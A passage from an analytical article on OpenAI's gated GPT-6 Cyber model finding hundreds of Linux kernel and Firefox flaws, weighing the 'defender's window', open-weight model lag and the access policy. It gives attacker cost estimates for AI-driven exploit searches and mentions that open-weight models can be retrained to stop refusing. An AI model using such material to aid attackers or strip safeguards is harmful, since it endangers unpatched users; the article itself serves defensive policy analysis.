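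Monitoring creates a problem for customers because their sessions can contain details of unfixed flaws. In late October OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would start using data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some members objected that they would be helping to train a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent misuse.

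### Firefox

OpenAI's researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, rated high severity. They judged another 30 known problems to be more serious than Mozilla had thought, and Mozilla began fixing them. EconoTimes points out that Mozilla's security notice for Firefox 159 credits OpenAI's staff for some of the flaws but gives no total. Browser makers have spent years hardening their code against malicious websites, so neglect is unlikely to explain the 81 serious flaws.

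Johnson overstates the repairs when he writes that the owners had patched all the flaws in Firefox and Linux. Riley reports fixes for "many" of the Firefox flaws, and OpenAI had not sent most of its Linux reports by then. Mozilla has an easier job than the kernel developers because it controls both the code and the updates, and most copies of Firefox update themselves.

### Whether defenders can repair the flaws first

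OpenAI argues that defenders should get early access because they have a limited time before attackers get similar tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls this period a "defender's window". The kernel contains a finite number of flaws, so each one that defenders repair leaves attackers with fewer to use on updated machines.

How long the window lasts depends on how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading closed models. People can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, and no company can cut off their access. If the lag in security work is six to seven months, an open-weight model as good as the one OpenAI used in mid-October would appear between mid-April and mid-May 2027.

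The kernel developers could probably fix most of the 948 flaws by then, provided that OpenAI finishes its own review in time. At the end of the study, 887 still had no fix in mainline. Fixing them over 28 weeks would mean about 32 a week. The developers fix nearly 2,000 CVE-listed flaws per version, or around 200 a week, so the extra work would be about 15%, which is a lot to ask of people who are already overwhelmed.

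Getting the fixes onto machines is harder. Laptops that update themselves and servers that restart every month can still have them well before an open-weight model matches OpenAI's, but a router that no longer gets updates will stay unpatched.

If open-weight models continue to lag behind OpenAI's, defenders would benefit even after next spring. By the time an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI and its customers should have a better model, which they can use to find flaws months before most attackers can. This would protect any machine that gets the fixes before open-weight models catch up. It would also help with the new flaws that developers keep adding as they write new code.

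The weakness in this argument is that defenders have to repair nearly every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works. If developers fixed 95% of the 948 flaws by May, about 47 would remain. An attacker who then repeated the whole search at October's cost would pay about $26,000 for each remaining flaw, compared with $1,280 per flaw in October. That twentyfold increase would put off some attackers, but a gang that expects a million-dollar ransom can easily afford $26,000, and it can stop searching at the first flaw it finds. The gang would still need another way onto the victim's machine first, so other defences could stop it.

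Attackers also don't have to wait for a model as good as GPT-6 Cyber. Another company's AI tool had already found Copy Fail, and the resulting exploit was very stable, according to The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”*. In August OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated only High, had found more than 400 flaws that could lead to privilege escalation in the kernel of a popular, unnamed operating system. An open-weight model could reach that level well before May, and such a model would be good enough for an attacker who needs only one flaw.

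There is therefore still time to prevent attackers from finding root flaws by the hundred, but it may already be too late to prevent a skilled group from finding one. Restricting GPT-6 Cyber still makes sense, because a criminal with hundreds of exploits can switch to another whenever developers fix a flaw. The restriction's effect also depends on other companies doing something similar. In September, Google gave vetted defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model, and a week later Anthropic reorganised its programme for security users into three access tiers, according to Riley.

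### What OpenAI published and who was left out

OpenAI withheld the new exploitation techniques but published the pipeline's stages, results and costs. Attackers could have guessed most of the stages, since OpenAI had described a similar process for Aardvark a year earlier. The costs are more useful to them, because a criminal group that was unsure whether to pay for such a search now knows that one worked and roughly what it cost. Defenders needed the same information to decide how urgently to update shared servers and switch off kernel features they don't use. Publishing was probably the right choice, because several other groups were already finding kernel flaws with AI, and attackers could see that.

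In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), O'Shei, a software developer who teaches at a Paris university, criticises the access policy but not the publication. O'Shei accepts that unrestricted access would invite misuse faster than maintainers could review code, but objects that large companies get the model while independent maintainers, whose software those companies rely on, get the reports it produces.

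O'Shei also claims that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. The Linux run suggests otherwise, because the agents reproduced 1,724 flaws but developed working root exploits for only 948. If the two skills were the same, OpenAI could not offer one without the other, yet Daybreak Blue lets maintainers find and repair flaws with a model that refuses most requests for exploits.

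The objection about independent maintainers is stronger. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals as well as companies, is extending early Astra access to more individual researchers through Daybreak Blue, and gives credits to projects in Patch the Planet. These measures help maintainers find and fix flaws, but a volunteer with forty crash reports may most need to know which ones an attacker could turn into root access, and a model that refuses to write exploits cannot fully test that. OpenAI could run those tests for maintainers and send them only the results, which would help them decide what to fix first without giving anyone else access to GPT-6 Cyber.
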